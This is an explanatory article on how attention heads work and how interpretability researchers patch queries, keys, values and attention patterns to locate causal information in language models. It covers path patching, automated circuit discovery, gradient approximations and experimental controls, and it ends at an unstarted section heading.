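# Queries, keys and values in attention heads: which part carries the causal information, and how late heads use it

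## How an attention head works and what a patch measures

An attention head is the part of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. It uses three kinds of vector. Queries and keys determine how strongly each earlier word counts, and values hold the information the head takes from that word. When a model answers correctly because a head attended to the right word, the information behind the answer may have come from which word was attended to or from the value taken from it. Researchers separate the two by running the model on one input, replacing a single vector with one from another input, and measuring how much the prediction changes.

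### From text to next-token scores

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). At every position, the model predicts the next token. It gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

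The model keeps one vector per position. The vector starts out representing the token, and each layer reads it and adds something to it, so at any layer it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream, and later work on heads has largely kept the paper's vocabulary. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns it into logits.

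Multilayer perceptrons and attention heads both write to the residual stream. Multilayer perceptrons work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. A causal mask lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. By the middle layers, heads in earlier layers may have written information about other words into the residual stream at the word "store", so a head that reads from that position may pick up information about those words too.

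### One head, step by step

Take the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", for which the natural next token is "Mary", and consider one head as it works at the last position, "to". Call the residual stream there x_t, and the residual stream at any position the head can see x_i. The head has four matrices, which stay the same for every input. Three of them produce its vectors:

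q = W_Q x_t

k_i = W_K x_i

v_i = W_V x_i

The query q comes from the reading position, while keys and values come from every visible position. All three are short, often 64 or 128 entries, so a head picks up only a narrow slice of the residual stream. The head then takes the dot product of its query with each key and scales it:

s_i = q · k_i / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Without the division, scores would tend to grow with d. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

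α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

These weights, which sum to one, are the attention pattern at that position. A change to one key shifts all of them. Suppose only three positions matter, with scores of 3 for "Mary", 1 for the first "John" and 0 for "store". The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a change to the key at "John" raises its score to 3, the weight on "Mary" falls to about 0.49, although the score for "Mary" has not changed.

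Last, the head adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and its fourth matrix maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream:

z = Σ_i α_i v_i

output = W_O z

The model adds this output to the residual stream at "to", where later layers can read it. The formulas leave out two details of real models that don't change the sequence of steps. Real models normalise the residual stream before a head reads it, and they also encode word order, which many do by rotating the queries and keys.

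The heads in a layer run in parallel. Programs usually stack the z vectors of all heads and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of separate outputs, one per head. To alter a single head, an experimenter has to change its z vector before the multiplication. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way of writing the code instead changes the attention module's final output, after the matrix has mixed the heads together.

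### QK and OV circuits

Put the definitions of q, k and v into the score and the output, and the four matrices collapse into two products:

s_i = x_tᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_i / √d

output = Σ_i α_i (W_O W_V) x_i

The first product is the core of what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which sets where the head reads. The second is the core of the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes for each token it reads. (In their one-layer models they extend both products out to the vocabulary, so that each circuit becomes a table with tokens on both sides.)

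A flaw in those one-layer models illustrates the division. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because no part of the head acts on all three tokens at once. The QK circuit computes a weight from "keep" and either "in" or "at". The OV circuit acts on "keep" alone and raises "mind" and "bay" together.

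Elhage and colleagues also propose a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. The nonlinearity in a head comes from computing the pattern, because each score multiplies two residual-stream vectors together and the softmax makes every weight depend on all the scores. With the pattern fixed, replacing one value v_i with v_i′ changes z by exactly α_i(v_i′ − v_i). Replacing the query can change the whole pattern when the pattern is recomputed.

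The two circuits are algebraically separate, but they use the same residual stream. The key and the value at position i are both computed from the vector x_i, so a different word there can change the weight, the content, or both, and you can't tell which from the head's output alone.

### How earlier heads feed later ones

In a model with several layers, a later head can read the outputs of earlier heads from the residual stream through its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. An earlier output that enters through the queries or keys changes where the later head reads, while one that enters through the values changes what information it moves. In V-composition, the two heads act much like a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.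 Q- and K-composition cannot be reduced to one head in this way, because the earlier output changes the later head's attention pattern itself.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies an example of each in GPT-2 small. OpenAI released this model in 2019, and researchers still use it as a test bed. It has 12 layers of 12 heads. The output of a layer 3 head that detects repeated names feeds into the values of a layer 7 head, whose output feeds into the queries of a layer 9 head. The layer 9 head then attends less to the repeated name and copies the other name to the output.

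The induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before, shows how an earlier head can affect a key. If a text contains "Mary Smith" and later "Mary" again, an early head at "Smith" reads the previous token and writes information about "Mary" into the residual stream there. At the second "Mary", the induction head forms its query from "Mary". Its key at "Smith" contains the information the early head wrote, so the query and key match even though "Mary" and "Smith" are different words. The induction head then puts its attention weight on "Smith", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Smith" as the next token.

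Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The induction heads in their two-layer model still attended to the right places. The team later found a bug in the code behind its diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram still showed the link from the previous-token head through the keys, but it also showed that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens as well, so the circuit is somewhat more complicated than the minimal version.

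### Grouped-query attention

In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. *PeekKV* (2026) notes that most open-weight models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, now use grouped-query attention instead. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) divides the query heads into groups, and all the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. Using a single group gives multi-query attention, an older scheme, and using as many groups as heads gives the original design.

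The motive is speed, because a model that generates text has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and having fewer of them reduces the amount to load. On Google's T5 XXL, eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score across summarisation, translation and question answering went from 47.2 to 47.1. A single group took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6.

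Patching a single head is more complicated when heads share keys and values. According to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value pairs per layer, and LLaMA3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B has 32 and 8. Each stored key or value therefore serves seven heads in the first model and four in the second. Replacing a query directly affects one head, but replacing a stored key or value affects the whole group unless the experimenter gives one head its own altered copy.

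### Activation patching

It is hard to tell from the weights alone which heads feed which, and through which channel. Merullo and colleagues tried the weight-based score that Elhage and colleagues had used on toy models, but in GPT-2 small it did not reliably rank pairs of heads known to interact above random pairs. They got clear signals only after breaking each matrix into simpler components. Most researchers intervene on a running model instead.

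Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses this pair of prompts:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, **John** gave the bag to"
- "When John and Mary went to the store, **Mary** gave the bag to"

The two prompts differ in one word, which changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". The experiment takes three runs. In the donor run, the model processes the first prompt and the researcher saves its internal states. In the recipient run, the model processes the second prompt without intervention. In the third run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the researcher overwrites its state at one chosen point with the saved one and lets the model recompute everything after it. If the prediction moves towards "Mary", the replaced state carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

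This pair of prompts cannshow how GPT-2 recognises that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name and patching only detects the effects of differences between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the states that track the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the states that track the language. A patching result therefore applies only to the pair of prompts, or the set of similar pairs, used in the experiment.

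The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that favours both names equally has no effect on it. Probabilities behave less well: as Heimersheim and Nanda note, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. To compare heads and prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the logit difference (LD) into a normalised recovery:

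recovery = (LD_patched − LD_recipient) / (LD_donor − LD_recipient)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means that the recipient favours the donor's answer as strongly as the donor did. If the donor run has a logit difference of +3 and the recipient run has −3, a patch that brings the recipient to 0 has a recovery of 0.5. Recovery is negative when the patch moves the prediction away from the donor's answer.

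With the same numbers, a patch that broke the model, leaving it with no preference between the names, would also bring the logit difference to 0 and give a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. If the "John" logit has fallen but the "Mary" logit has not risen, the patch may have transferred nothing.

Nanda's own experiment is an example of a sound result. He replaced the whole residual stream in GPT-2 small, one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, the information was at the third name, where the prompts differ. From layers 7 and 8 onwards, it was at the last token. Something in those layers had moved it, and other work identifies the heads that do this. He adds that the experiment shows where the information is, but not what the model computes with it.

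Recovery can also measure how much of an effect travels through each route. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) applies such patches to two-layer models. In 31 of them, patching the first layer's attention output recovered a large fraction of the difference between the two inputs, while patching the second layer's recovered almost none. Patching the connection that bypasses attention recovered 0.469 of the difference on its own, and together with the attention output it accounted for all of it.

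The choice of recipient prompt can greatly change the effect a patch measures. Some early studies added random noise to the vectors of the important tokens instead of swapping a word. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and found that noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping words.

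A researcher can patch the whole residual stream, one head's z, or a narrower component. Because z is the sum of the head's values weighted by its attention, patching it shows that the head matters but not whether the information came through the queries, keys or values. Distinguishing these requires patching each one separately or using path patching, which restricts a change to one route through the model.

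### Restoring a correct state, or damaging one

The John and Mary prompts are mirror images, so it hardly matters which one acts as donor. Often, though, only one prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the direction of the patch determines what it tests. Placing a state from the working run in the failing run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction, which they call noising, tests whether the behaviour depends on the state being replaced. They stress that the two methods can give different results.

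Their illustration uses three components, A, B and C, with only C connected to the output. If C needs correct input from both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but damaging either one breaks it. If C needs correct input from only one of them, restoring either one restores the behaviour, and damaging only one has no visible effect. A match between a query and a key is close to the first case, because a restored query may not match any key if the keys still come from the failing run.

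The second case occurs in real models with backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the head that normally performs a task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A damaging patch can therefore make an important head look minor.

"Enough to restore" also has a narrow meaning here. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that recovery is an effect of replacement within the full model, with the rest of it still running, and does not prove that the chosen heads could do the job by themselves. A state taken from a late layer also depends on every earlier layer in the donor run, so restoring a late head's output may bring back the right answer even though a much earlier component computed it.

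### Why a high attention weight is not causal evidence

A high attention weight does not prove that a token mattered. The weight α_i multiplies the token's value vector, so if that vector is small, even a large weight adds little to the head's output. Elhage and colleagues report that this happens regularly, because heads with nothing to match put their weight on a default token, often the first in the text, whose value vector is small. They suggest scaling each weight by the length of its value vector before plotting the attention pattern. This helps, but even a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the logits in question.

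Attention patterns also don't show composition between heads. An induction head's pattern correctly shows it attending to "Smith", but it doesn't show the earlier head that made the match possible, or that the match depends on the token before "Smith".

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which different attention patterns produced identical outputs, and in which attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a token's importance. Removing highly attended tokens often changed little, while removing low-weight tokens sometimes caused severe failures.

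Whole heads can show the same gap between attention and effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrate their attention about equally sharply, but zeroing one affects the output far more than zeroing the other, which has almost no effect. TabPFN is not a language model, and the second head may matter more than this result suggests, because another component could have compensated for its loss. Even so, the sharpness of their attention would not have shown which head the output depended on.

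## Patching queries, keys and values one at a time

To find whether information entered a head through its query, keys or values, researchers replace one of the three and leave the other two as they were in the recipient run. They patch the query at the token the head attends from, which for next-token prediction is usually the last one in the text, and patch keys and values at the tokens the head attends to.

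### What each patch replaces

To patch a query, the researcher saves the head's query at the reading token in the donor run and writes it over the query at the same token in the recipient run. The head then scores the new query against the recipient's own keys, and its attention pattern and output follow from those scores.

A key patch replaces the keys at one or more of the tokens the head reads. It can affect the head's attention from several positions, because every later token compares its own query with the same key. A researcher interested only in the last token recomputes the scores for that token alone.

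A value patch changes only the values the head adds up, leaving the attention scores and pattern unchanged. The researcher chooses which tokens' values to replace. For example, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma et al., 2026) replaced the values from one token at a time to test which token the information came from.

Researchers also use two coarser patches. A pattern patch replaces all the attention weights at the reading token, which has the same effect as replacing the query and every key together. An output patch replaces z.

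| Patch | Where it acts | What the head recomputes | What it keeps from the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | reading token | scores, pattern, output | keys, values |
| Key | tokens read | scores, pattern, output | query, values |
| Value | tokens read | output | query, keys, pattern |
| Pattern | reading token | output | values |
| Output z | reading token | nothing | nothing |

After any of these patches, the later layers run as usual on the changed residual stream. A value patch in layer 5 can therefore change the query of a head in layer 9, and with it which positions that head attends to. The information then enters through the layer 5 head's values but reaches the logits through the layer 9 head's attention pattern. To exclude such routes, a researcher can keep the later attention patterns as they were in the unpatched recipient run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that freezing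 the attention weights separates the paths that run through the weights from those that run through the values.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) show in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* that pattern and output patches measure different things. They trained small transformers to name the node at the end of a walk through a graph in which every node points to one other node. Suppose the donor run is at node C, and its graph links C to D. The recipient run is at node A, and its graph links A to B and C to E. Without a patch, the recipient answers B. If one head in the recipient run gets the donor's pattern, it should read the entry for C in the recipient's own graph, which should change the answer to E. If the head gets the donor's output instead, the answer should change to D.

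The results mostly matched this prediction, with the pattern patch producing E in 77.8% of cases and the output patch producing D in 80.9%. In Ouro-2.6B, a language model that Wu and colleagues tested on a similar task in words, the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%. The output patch alone could not have shown whether the head had brought over a choice of where to read or the content it found there.

### Splitting the change in a head's output

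Write α_i and v_i for the recipient's weights and values, and Δα_i and Δv_i for the donor's minus the recipient's. The donor's output is then Σ (α_i + Δα_i)(v_i + Δv_i). Multiplying this out and subtracting the recipient's output, Σ α_i v_i, leaves

Δz = Σ Δα_i v_i + Σ α_i Δv_i + Σ Δα_i Δv_i

or, for short, Δz = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv.

Here Δα·v is the effect of patching only the pattern, and α·Δv is the effect of patching only the values. The interaction term, Δα·Δv, appears only when both change. It is large when the head moves its weight towards tokens whose values have also changed. It is zero if every value changes by the same amount, because any weight one token gains is lost by other tokens.

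A small example shows how much the interaction can matter. A head reads two tokens, and its query, keys and values are single numbers. The softmax weights depend only on the difference between the two scores, which is the query times the gap between the two keys.

In the donor run, the query is ln 9 and the key gap is 1. Their product, the score difference, is ln 9, so the odds between the two tokens are 9 to 1 and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The values are +2 and −2, so the output is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. In the recipient run, the query is ln 2.25 and the key gap is 0.5. The score difference is ln 1.5, so the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The values are −1 and +1, so the output is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The table gives the output for every combination.

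| Query | Keys | Values | Weight on first token | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipient | recipient | recipient | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |
| donor | recipient | recipient | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| recipient | donor | recipient | 0.69 | −0.38 | −0.18 |
| donor | donor | recipient | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| recipient | recipient | donor | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 |
| donor | recipient | donor | 0.75 | 1.00 | +1.20 |
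| recipient | donor | donor | 0.69 | 0.77 | +0.97 |
| donor | donor | donor | 0.90 | 1.60 | +1.80 |

The pattern patch alone, in the fourth row, changes the output by −0.6 because it moves weight onto the first token, which still has the value −1 in the recipient. The value patch alone changes the output by +0.6. Both patches together change it by +1.8. Since the two separate effects cancel, the interaction term, 0.3 × 3 + (−0.3) × (−3) = 1.8, accounts for the whole difference between the runs. Someone who ran only the separate patches and added the results would wrongly conclude that the head has no net effect.

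The query and key patches also interact within the attention pattern. Replacing only the query raises the weight on the first token from 0.6 to 0.75, and replacing only the keys raises it to 0.69. These increases sum to about 0.24, but replacing both raises the weight by 0.3. The score is a product of query and key, so part of its change appears only when both are replaced. The query patch adds 0.69 to the score difference and the key patch adds 0.41, but replacing both adds 1.79.

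The split of Δz is exact because z is a sum of products. It does not carry over exactly to the logit difference, because the later layers are nonlinear. To measure the interaction's effect on the prediction, researchers have to run the patches separately and together and compare the logits.

### Order-averaged shares

To get one number per channel, a study can apply the patches one after the other, record how much each adds, and average over the possible orders. In the example, patching the pattern first adds −0.6, and patching the values next adds 2.4. In the other order, the values add 0.6 and the pattern adds 1.2. The averages are 0.3 for the pattern and 1.5 for the values, which add up to the full 1.8.

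This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. With two parts, each part's share is its effect alone plus half the interaction. The equal split is a convention, and no measurement supports it over another split. A reader also can't tell from the pattern's share of +0.3 that patching the pattern alone moves the output the wrong way.

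The shares also depend on how finely the researcher divides the head. Treating queries and keys as separate parts and averaging over all six orders gives 0.21 for the query, 0.15 for the keys and 1.44 for the values. The values' share drops from 1.5 to 1.44, although the head is unchanged. For these reasons, it seems best to report the output of each combination alongside any shares.

### The direction of the patch

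Patching the same example in the other direction gives different effects. Placing the recipient's pattern in the donor run lowers the output from 1.6 to 0.4, a loss of 1.2. Placing the recipient's values there instead lowers it to −0.8, a loss of 2.4. The value patch therefore has an effect of 0.6 in one direction and 2.4 in the other. The pattern patch lowers the output in both directions, even though adding the donor's pattern to the recipient run should help restore the donor's output.

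Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the same gap exists for whole components. Restoring a component in the failing run measures its effect while the rest of the model is in the failing state. Damaging it in the working run measures that effect plus an interaction with everything that bypasses the component. If Y(rest, component) is the logit difference when each comes from the working run (w) or the failing run (f), the interaction is

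Y(w, w) − Y(f, w) − Y(w, f) + Y(f, f)

Restoring one head in GPT-2 small raises the logit difference by 2.575 on average, but damaging it lowers the difference by only 0.294.

The interaction depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that it cannot exceed the product of how far the component moves between the two runs, how far the rest of the model moves, and how strongly the later layers curve. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by either direction gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.996. When the second prompt replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

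Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a reason not to always use nearly identical prompts. Some heads in GPT-2 small detect that a name occurs twice, and they contribute almost entirely through interactions with later heads. When both prompts contain a repeated name, all four induction heads in this group drop out of the top 26. Similar prompts also don't guarantee that the interaction inside a head is small, because the head multiplies attention weights by values. If a one-word change shifts both the weight and the value on the same token, the product of the two shifts remains.

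### Prompts that give each channel its own answer

Gandikota and colleagues built their prompts so that the model's answer shows what kind of information a patch moved. Most patching studies instead measure how far a patch moves one logit difference, and have to infer the kind of information. Gandikota and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes both images and text. Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and the model answers questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

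The donor and the recipient differ in both image and question. Say the recipient's question is about the star and the donor's is about the heart. Gandikota and colleagues patched a few heads in the middle layers at the word that names the shape, where those heads read the image:

- Donor queries in eight heads made the recipient name the letter inside the heart in its own image, in 81.0% of cases. The patch had transferred the request.
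- Donor keys for the image, again in eight heads, made it look for the star where the donor's image had one, in 83.1% of cases. The patch had transferred the layout.
- Both together sent it to the panel where the donor's image had the heart, in 95.0% of cases.

In every case the model then read the letter from the recipient's own image, at the panel the patch had selected. When 16 closely overlapping heads read the donor's image values instead, the answer stayed the same in 95.4% of cases. According to Gandikota and colleagues, this is because the values at that stage carry only the location of a panel, which is the same in both images, and other heads fetch the letter later.

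This design is more informative than a recovery score, because a patch that only disturbs the model is unlikely to produce the one letter that the hypothesis predicts. It can also show when a patch transfers more information than intended. In 8.1% of cases the query patch directed the recipient to the donor's panel, which suggests that some of the patched queries already contained the location as well as the request. Such designs need a task in which request, layout and content can vary independently, which many tasks in ordinary text don't allow.

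### Path patching into one channel

If a query patch has a large effect, the next question is which earlier component wrote the information into that query. Replacing an earlier head's output does not answer it, since the output also reaches the later head's keys and values, and other heads besides. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this purpose. To measure how an earlier head, the sender, affects the query of a later head, the receiver, they proceed as follows:

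1. Run the model on the donor prompt and on the recipient prompt, and save all activations.
2. Run the recipient prompt again, with every head's output fixed at its recipient value except the sender's, which takes its donor value. Multilayer perceptrons and normalisation steps run normally.
3. During that run, save the query that the receiver would compute. The receiver's own output is fixed, so the new query has no effect yet.
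4. Run the recipient prompt one last time without fixing anything, overwrite the receiver's query with the saved one, and let the model recompute everything after it.

The effect of the path is the change in logit difference between an ordinary run on the recipient prompt and this last run. To test the keys or values, the researcher saves and overwrites the receiver's keys or values at the tokens it reads. To measure the sender's direct effect on the output, the researcher uses the final residual stream as the receiver.

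Fixing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route that carries the sender's change through a third head. Routes through multilayer perceptrons remain, so a "direct" effect here can still pass through them. Wang and colleagues patched activations from a version of the prompt with three unrelated names (the donor) into the prompt that the model answers correctly (the recipient), so each patch damages the model's performance. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs.

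One head's effect on another can differ in direction depending on whether it acts through the second head's queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the John and Mary example, and found early heads whose effect through the keys of a later group of heads was the reverse of their effect through that group's values. Patching an early head's whole output mixes the two effects.

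Path patching holds all the other heads fixed, so it can't show how heads within a group work together. When later heads in a group depended on earlier ones, Wang and colleagues went back to ordinary activation patching, in which every later head responds to the patch.

### Circuit graphs with an edge for each channel

Running path patching on every pair of components would map the whole model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) automates a version of this search with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm treats the model as a graph in which every attention head has separate inputs for queries, keys and values, and every earlier component has an edge to each of these inputs.

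Such edges are easy to patch because the residual stream is a sum. To patch the edge from an earlier component u into a head's query, the researcher takes the residual stream that the head reads, subtracts u's recipient output and adds u's donor output. The head then computes its query from this altered vector, and its keys and values from the unaltered one.

This level of detail takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons. Counting the token embedding as a source and the logits as a destination, the graph has 32,491 edges, and 31,320 of them end in a query, key or value. If each head had one input instead of three, the graph would have 11,611 edges.

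ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It patches each edge in turn with activations from a contrasting prompt and removes the edge if the model's output distribution changes by less than a chosen threshold. The edges that remain form the proposed circuit. Since each decision depends on which edges the algorithm has already removed, the final circuit can vary with the order of the tests as well as with the threshold.

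Later methods speed this up by using gradients to estimate the effect of all edges. Edge attribution patching, by Syed and colleagues, takes the gradient at a single point, while Hanna and colleagues (2024) average it over several points between the two inputs.

A researcher cannot predict the effect of patching many edges or heads together from their individual effects, and computing those effects faster doesn't solve this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched the heads outside a known 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small with activations from a contrasting prompt. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had already patched the circuit's own heads in the same way. Whether the outside heads helped or hurt therefore depended on whether the circuit was patched.

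### Gradient approximations and saturated attention

A separate run for every head, position and channel soon becomes too slow. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a shortcut. It treats the model as linear around the recipient run, so that the effect of replacing an activation a with its donor value a′ is approximately

(a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the logit difference and the gradient comes from the recipient run. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply everything needed to estimate every patch at once. For patches of each head at each position in GPT-2 XL, on a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda puts the saving at about a factor of 30,000. The same three passes can also estimate the effect of each head's output on the queries, keys and values of every later head.

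He reports that the approximation is decent for small activations such as head outputs and poor for the whole residual stream. It leaves out interactions because it estimates each change with everything else held fixed. In the worked example, it would estimate −0.6 for the pattern and +0.6 for the values, and nothing would indicate the missing 1.8.

Softmax can also make gradient estimates inaccurate for query and key patches. When a head reads two tokens, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the first token's attention weight, α, by about α(1 − α) times that amount. At a weight of 0.6, this factor is 0.24, and the estimated rise from patching in the donor's query is 0.17, close to the actual rise of 0.15. But if the recipient's score difference is 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the factor is only 0.0025. If the patch changes the score difference to −2, the gradient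 estimate is a fall of 0.02, but the weight actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12.

A head with such saturated attention appears not to depend on its query or keys, even though patching in the donor's query or keys would redirect its attention almost completely. Value patches don't have this problem, because z is linear in the values at any attention weight. A gradient-based screen can therefore make values look more important than queries and keys for reasons unrelated to the model.

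AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this. For a query patch, it computes the new attention pattern exactly, by putting the donor's query through the softmax, and applies the gradient only from the weights onwards. The estimate becomes

Σ Δα_i · ∂L/∂α_i

with the true Δα_i in place of a linear guess. For a key patch, it does the same at each later position that reads the key. In the saturated example, this recovers the full fall of 0.88 in the weight. Everything after the attention pattern is still a linear approximation. AtP* has a second correction, for cases in which a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers cancel in the gradient.

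Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidates, which researchers then confirm with exact patches. He points out that missing a component is much worse than a false positive when searching for candidates. Confirming the top candidates catches false positives but misses any saturated head that wasn't among them, so it is worth running exact query and key patches on some low-scoring heads too.

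### Shared keys, misaligned tokens and rotary encoding

Under grouped-query attention, overwriting a stored key or value affects every head in the group. In Gandikota and colleagues' model, four query heads share each set of keys. Their key patch affects only one head because it recomputes that head's scores with the donor's keys, while the other three keep using the recipient's. Another solution is to give each head its own copy of the keys and values. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, notes that the TransformerLens library copies the key and value matrices for every query head when it loads a model. Output patches don't need this precaution, because each query head has its own z even when it shares its keys and values.

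Replacing the shared key or value can still give a valid result, but the result applies to every head in the group, and Gemma 2-2B has two heads per group.

Misaligned tokens cause errors that are easier to overlook. A pattern patch copies attention weights by position, so if "Mary" is the fifth token in the donor and the sixth in the recipient, the weight meant for "Mary" is applied to the token before it. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* therefore uses single-token names, puts them at the same positions in both prompts and keeps the prompts the same length, adding filler words if necessary. Wessel samples only words that form a single token and don't merge with the neighbouring separator, and checks the length of every prompt.

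Some experiments need prompts of different lengths. Wessel's donor prompts contain ten worked examples of a rule and her recipient prompts contain one or none, so most of the donor's tokens have no counterpart. She copies head outputs between positions that play the same role, such as the last token of the prompt's query. This works across different lengths, but it can't separate the effects of a head's queries, keys and values.

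Rotary position encoding complicates query and key patches. Models that use it rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. A key saved after the rotation contains the donor token's position. If the researcher inserts it at another position, the head computes its score as if the token were still at its old position. Gandikota and colleagues save queries after the rotation, which is safe because their two runs use the same positions. When positions differ, the researcher should save the vectors before the rotation and insert them before the rotation in the recipient run. The standard design does not rotate values. A patch to any of the three vectors may still carry information about position that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

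### Controls

The basic control is to apply the same patch to heads that should not matter. Gandikota and colleagues match each selected head with a random one from the same layer, because a head's layer affects how much it can change the output. Replacing the outputs of 16 selected heads at the shape word moved the answer to the predicted letter in 85.9% of cases, while the same patch on 16 random heads did so in at most 0.1%. Without this comparison, a large effect might only mean that the model is sensitive to patching at that layer.

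A second group of heads in the same model carries the chosen location from the question to the token just before the answer. Giving these heads donor values at the shape word alone changed the answer as predicted in 47.3% of cases. Doing the same at the question mark after it worked in 9.9% of cases, and no other single token exceeded 0.2%. Gandikota and colleagues obtained 87.5% by patching all earlier tokens together, so the information is spread over more than one token, which a test of the shape word alone would have missed.

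Varying the donor also helps. Wessel used donors that follow the same rule as the recipient but share none of its words. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching one group of heads from these donors raised accuracy on one of her two rules to 83%, the same as with donors whose words matched, so the heads' outputs carried the rule. In Gemma 2-2B, the mismatched donors produced only about 69% of the effect, so the specific words account for some of it.

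Wu and colleagues patched in both directions and used several of these controls. They had trained a small linear map that alters the state of their models and so changes which answer comes next, and they tested whether attention patterns carry its effect. In Ouro, the unaltered model answered none of 256 questions correctly. With attention patterns from the altered run, it answered 248 correctly, close to the altered model's 251. It still answered none correctly with value patches alone, patterns from an unrelated graph, patterns from the wrong stage of the computation, or patches on comparison heads.

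The results were less clear-cut in their small graph models. Patching patterns from the altered run into the unaltered run raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and the reverse patch lowered the altered run's accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. The patterns clearly matter, but neither patch moved accuracy all the way to the other run's level, so something else must also contribute.

In a model with more than a thousand heads, some will score well by chance on any small set of prompts, so the selected heads should be tested on prompts that weren't used to select them. Gandikota and colleagues ranked all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of prompts, used another 100 pairs to choose how many heads to patch together, and reported results on 500 other pairs. They kept the two directions of each pair together when computing confidence intervals, because the two are not independent observations.

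A single pair of prompts is rarely enough. In the TransformerLens demonstration, GPT-2 small's logit difference ranges from 1.72 to 5.77 across eight similar sentences, averaging 3.55. Part of this variation comes from a bias unrelated to the task. GPT-2 small gives "John" a logit about one higher than "Mary" whatever the sentence, because "John" is the more common name. Using two versions of each sentence, one with each name as the correct answer, cancels that bias.

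Finally, replacing an activation with its own value from the same run should change nothing. Wu and colleagues ran this test on their attention code, and the predictions stayed the same. The test takes one extra run and catches errors that alter the written value, such as saving a key before the rotation and writing it back afterward. It doesn't catch a patch that reaches too many heads, because overwriting a shared key with its own value changes nothing for any head that uses it.

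## Queries and keys: when the choice of source carries the information

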